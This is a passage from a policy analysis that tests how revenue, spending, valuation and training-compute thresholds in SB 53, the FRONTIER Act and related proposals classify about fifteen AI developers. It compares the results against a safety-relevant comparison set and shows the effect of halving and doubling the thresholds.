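| Meta | about 201 A | about 57 A | over 1,500 M | about 52 E |
| Microsoft (year to June) | 282 A | about 32 A | over 3,000 M | – |
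| Amazon | about 717 A | over 100 A | over 2,000 M | – |
| xAI | over 0.5, with X E | 2.2 to 5.2 E | 113 C | 500 E |
| Mistral | about 0.13 E | – | about 14 C | about 21 E |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 4.2 E |
| Alibaba (year to March) | about 137 A | about 7.9 A | over 300 M | at least 7.9 E |
| Moonshot | – | – | 4.3 E | about 3.0 E |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.105 A | 0.46 A | about 6.6 M | about 4.4 E |
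| MiniMax | 0.078 A | about 0.25 A | about 6.5 M | about 5.2 E |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0 C | – | about 32 E | – |
| Thinking Machines | – | – | 12 E | – |

OpenAI's revenue figure comes from an audited statement that the company never filed publicly. The writer Ed Zitron published the statement and the Financial Times verified it, so Cape Fear Advisors tre

s the figures as reported rather than filed. The R&D figure comes from press coverage of OpenAI's leaked finances.

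Anthropic's R&D spending in 2025 can only be narrowed to a range of $1.20 billion to $11.1 billion. The lower limit is Tom's Hardware's estimate of the least that training, research and internal use took in computing in the first half of the year alone. The upper limit comes from the year's revenue and operating loss, which imply costs of $12.6 billion, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement, according to Financial Express. Excluding the settlement leaves $11.1 billion, but that includes the cost of serving customers. The true figure is probably well inside this range, since Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in 2025 at $7.3 billion.

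The xAI research figure is the weakest in the table. It covers only computing, and comes from dividing the estimated $500 million cost of training Grok 4 by the share of research computing that final training runs took at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (9.6% to 22.6%).

R&D figures for the large technology groups cover every product they make, and Amazon's also includes the cost of running some of its infrastructure. The valuations for Z.ai and MiniMax are from their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Anthropic's valuation is from September 2025, by which time it had tripled from $61.5 billion in March, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026).

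### Has any model passed 10^26 operations?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model meets the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which it places "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". That would put typical runs at 10^24 operations or fewer. But Meta stated in July 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the threshold.

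Epoch AI's estimates also contradict the stronger claim that no model exceeds 10^26. They put Grok 4 at five times that threshold. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for the model to be only at the threshold.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably passed the threshold too. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve 30% to 40% of that in training. At those speeds, the chip numbers and running times behind Epoch AI's cost estimate for the model imply between 0.9 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations, with a middle value of about 2.2 × 10^26. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, which is newer and better, below the threshold, so OpenAI's legal status depends on GPT-4.5.

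The Brookings article also estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's law, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a company has no duties under the law unless it has a model above the threshold or has begun to train one.

For several developers, the available evidence supports only a rough judgement:

- **Anthropic** has published no compute figures. But it released a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, which it had little reason to do unless it expected the law to cover it. The counts below treat it as above 10^26.
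- **Google** had computing equal to at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A twentieth of that could reach 10^26 in 66 days, so Google very probably has a model above the line, but the best-known estimate, for a 2023 Gemini model, is half of it.
- **Meta** announced in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth, and the published details imply about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. It may have started a larger run later that year.
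- **Microsoft** trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 H100s. At 35% of peak speed, these would need 22 days to reach 10^25 and more than seven months to reach 10^26.
- **Alibaba** trained Qwen3-Max, a model with more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, but did not disclose how many parameters work on each token. The model passes 10^25 if the number is at least 46 billion. It would need about 460 billion to pass 10^26, far more than similar models use.
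- **Mistral** trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. They would need about three years to reach 10^26.

Amazon, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines have disclosed too little even for this kind of estimate. The developers not mentioned here are all far below 10^26.

### A comparison set that ignores money

Counting a financial screen's errors requires a separate list of the developers that matter for safety. If that list depended on revenue or spending, the test would be partly circular. Four existing lists use other criteria.

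The first consists of companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 or joined later. They promised to publish plans for measuring and limiting severe risks. The second consists of companies that have published such a plan. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 20 signatories and 12 published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The third consists of the eight companies whose safety practices the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The fourth consists of developers whose models are publicly known to have been tested by government institutes, mainly AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States.

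| Developers | Seoul signatory | Published policy | Graded in the index | Tested by a government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Z.ai | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, Samsung, TII | Yes | – | – | – |
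| DeepSeek | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | – | Yes | – |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | Yes |
| SSI, Thinking Machines | – | – | – | – |

The lists differ most on companies that made voluntary safety commitments. Magic is a small American start-up that builds coding models, Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. All three have published safety policies, yet the index grades none of them. DeepSeek has signed no commitments and published no safety policy, although its open-weight models are among the most widely used.

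A published policy is weak evidence that a developer's models are dangerous. METR found that nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would trigger stronger protections. Those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies also focus on risks in particular uses, not only on catastrophes.

All 12 companies with policies are also Seoul signatories, which is unsurprising because the signatories promised to write one. Counting the pledge and the policy separately would give a company credit twice for the same decision. The comparison set therefore treats them as one criterion and includes any developer that meets at least two of these three:

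1. It signed the Seoul commitments or published a policy.
2. The Future of Life Institute graded it.
3. A government institute tested one of its models.

Seven developers qualify: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The evidence for the third criterion is the least complete, because institutes do not announce every test. If an institute has tested a Microsoft or Amazon model, that company also qualifies.

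The set is also more likely to omit secretive developers than those with public models. A laboratory that publishes nothing is hard to grade in an index, and a government institute may never get access to its models. "Wrongly included" in the counts below therefore means only that a developer is outside this set of seven, not that it poses no danger.

### How each rule classifies the developers

The next table applies the financial part of five rules as they would have stood on 1 January 2026. SB 53 uses 2025 revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's large-developer tier uses revenue and AI spending from 2023 to 2025. ARI stands for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The $10 billion valuation line is an example, not part of any bill. The last two columns show where each developer stands relative to the compute thresholds. A question mark means the evidence does not settle the result.

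| Developer | In the set | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | ARI | $10bn valuation | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
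| DeepSeek | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| Mistral | No | No | ? | No | ? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moonshot | No | ? | ? | ? | ? | No | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
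| SSI | No | No | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| Thinking Machines | No | No | No | ? | ? | Yes | ? | ? |

Some results are clear even when a developer's spending is unknown. SSI sells nothing, so it fails the revenue part of the FRONTIER Act's test regardless of its research budget. Thinking Machines had a product on sale for only three months of 2025 and almost certainly earned less than $50 million. Alibaba doesn't publish its AI spending, but it would need to spend only about 4% of its R&D budget on AI of any kind to reach $1 billion in three years.

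Z.ai falls just short of the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold on this earlier date, having spent about 5.9 billion yuan (roughly $830 million) on R&D from 2023 to 2025. It had passed the threshold by mid-2026.

Anthropic easily counts as a large developer under the bill and comes close to counting as a very large one. Its revenue for 2023 to 2025 was $5.012 billion, $12 million above the threshold for very large developers. To meet the $10 billion spending test as well, it would have to attribute about two-thirds of its costs, excluding the legal settlement, to AI development. That seems unlikely for those years, but its spending has since risen so fast that it probably qualified during 2026.

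The ARI results depend on whether "training" includes experiments. The table assumes it does, which puts Z.ai and MiniMax above $100 million, but each spent less than a third of that on final training runs.

### Counting the errors

Each range in the next table runs from the smallest to the largest number of errors possible given the question marks. California's law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal already contain a compute condition, and the table adds one to the ARI test and the valuation line to show what difference it would make. The condition is 10^25 for Anthropic's proposal and 10^26 for the other rules.

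| Rule | Money alone: wrongly included | Money alone: wrongly excluded | With compute: wrongly included | With compute: wrongly excluded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 53 | 3–4 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 2–4 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 3–5 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 2–4 |
| Anthropic | 2–6 | 1–2 | 0–5 | 2 |
| ARI | 4–8 | 0–1 | 0–4 | 2–4 |
| $10 billion valuation | 6 | 1–2 | 0–4 | 2–4 |

California's law and the FRONTIER Act give the same results once the compute condition applies. Both certainly or very probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and may cover Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This range of three to seven companies is close to the Brookings estimate of five to eight, and fits Representative Scott Franklin's description, in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, of a bill aimed at a "handful of companies". The changes Congress made between the June draft and the July bill therefore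 did not affect which of these 15 developers fell in the heavier tier on that date.

The compute condition removes Alibaba from both rules, and perhaps Microsoft and Amazon, but it certainly excludes DeepSeek and Z.ai too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the open-weight developers. At the $5 million a year per company assumed earlier, dropping Alibaba, Microsoft and Amazon would save $15 million a year. Missing DeepSeek and Z.ai could cost far more, though an American regulator would struggle to enforce duties on either.

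Anthropic's lower compute threshold clearly covers Google and Meta, since both have trained models well above 10^25. Under the 10^26 threshold, a regulator would have to obtain their training records to know whether they were covered. The lower threshold still misses DeepSeek and Z.ai. Including both in 2025 would have required a threshold of about 4 × 10^24, which the Swiss universities' Apertus model also exceeded.

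Only the ARI test has a financial part that, as written, covers Z.ai, because its $100 million threshold is low enough to include a follower that trains its models cheaply. The test also covers MiniMax and possibly four other developers outside the set. A regulator could accept these errors if the first duty were a short report, but less easily if it were a full audit.

The valuation screen definitely includes six developers that it shouldn't, more than any other screen. Mistral, SSI and Thinking Machines qualify because investors expect them to grow. The other three are large corporate groups whose share prices mostly reflect older businesses. The screen also misses Z.ai, whose value at listing was about two-thirds of the threshold.

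### Halving and doubling the amounts

If small changes to a threshold move many developers across it, the original amount deserves little confidence. The next table shows the results of halving and doubling every amount in each rule's financial test, leaving out the compute condition. Each cell gives the number of developers wrongly included, then the number wrongly excluded.

| Rule | Half the amount | As written | Double the amount |
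|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 53 | 3–4, 1–2 | 3–4, 1–2 | 3–4, 1–2 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 4–6, 0–1 | 3–5, 1–2 | 3–4, 1–2 |
| Anthropic | 2–7, 1–2 | 2–6, 1–2 | 2–5, 1–3 |
| ARI | 4–8, 0–1 | 4–8, 0–1 | 3–7, 0–1 |
| $10 billion valuation | 7, 0–1 | 6, 1–2 | 4, 1–2 |

Moving SB 53's revenue threshold anywhere between $250 million and $1 billion would not change which of these developers it covers, because none with a known revenue falls in that range. Mistral, the largest below the threshold, earned about $127 million, and Anthropic, the smallest clearly above it, earned $4.6 billion. The legislature's choice between $100 million and $500 million would have affected two of these companies in 2026, Mistral and Z.ai, and neither has a model known to exceed 10^26 training operations.

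Halving the FRONTIER Act's thresholds brings in Z.ai and, narrowly, MiniMax, which spent about $510 million on R&D over the three years. Halving Anthropic's thresholds does not bring in Z.ai, whose $460 million in 2025 is just under the halved research threshold of $500 million. Doubling Anthropic's thresholds leaves xAI in doubt, because the low end of its estimated research budget is only slightly above $2 billion.

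The valuation screen is the most sensitive to where the threshold is set. At $5 billion it includes both Z.ai and MiniMax, and at $20 billion it drops Mistral and Thinking Machines. The result also depends on the date. MiniMax's share price roughly doubled on its first day of trading, which took the company's valuation from well below $10 billion to above it in a few hours.

With the compute condition in place, the dollar amounts hardly affect which developers are covered. Halving or doubling them changes neither count for SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or the ARI test. Under Anthropic's proposal, halving the amounts could add Mistral, while doubling them could exclude xAI and would exclude Thinking Machines. Doubling the valuation line also excludes Thinking Machines. For the developers of 2025, moving the compute threshold would have changed the list far more than moving the dollar amounts.

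### What a different comparison set would change

The choice of comparison set affects the counts more than most of these adjustments do. If appearing on any one of the four lists were enough, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Mistral, Moonshot and MiniMax would join the set, bringing it to 13 of the 15 developers. SB 53's revenue test alone would then wrongly include no developers and wrongly exclude three to five. With the compute condition added, the test would wrongly exclude six to ten.

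The compute condition looks much worse on the broader set, because it no longer removes any wrong inclusions from SB 53 and adds several exclusions. But the broader set gives a Seoul signature the same weight as a government test, and MiniMax and Mistral qualify on that signature alone. The narrower set is a better guide to which developers need attention first, though a regulator that wanted early notice of new followers could reasonably use the broader one.

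Neither set includes SSI or Thinking Machines, which had released no models of their own by the end of 2025. If SSI secretly trained a powerful model that year, it should have been covered. Of the five financial tests, only the valuation threshold without its compute condition is certain to have covered it.
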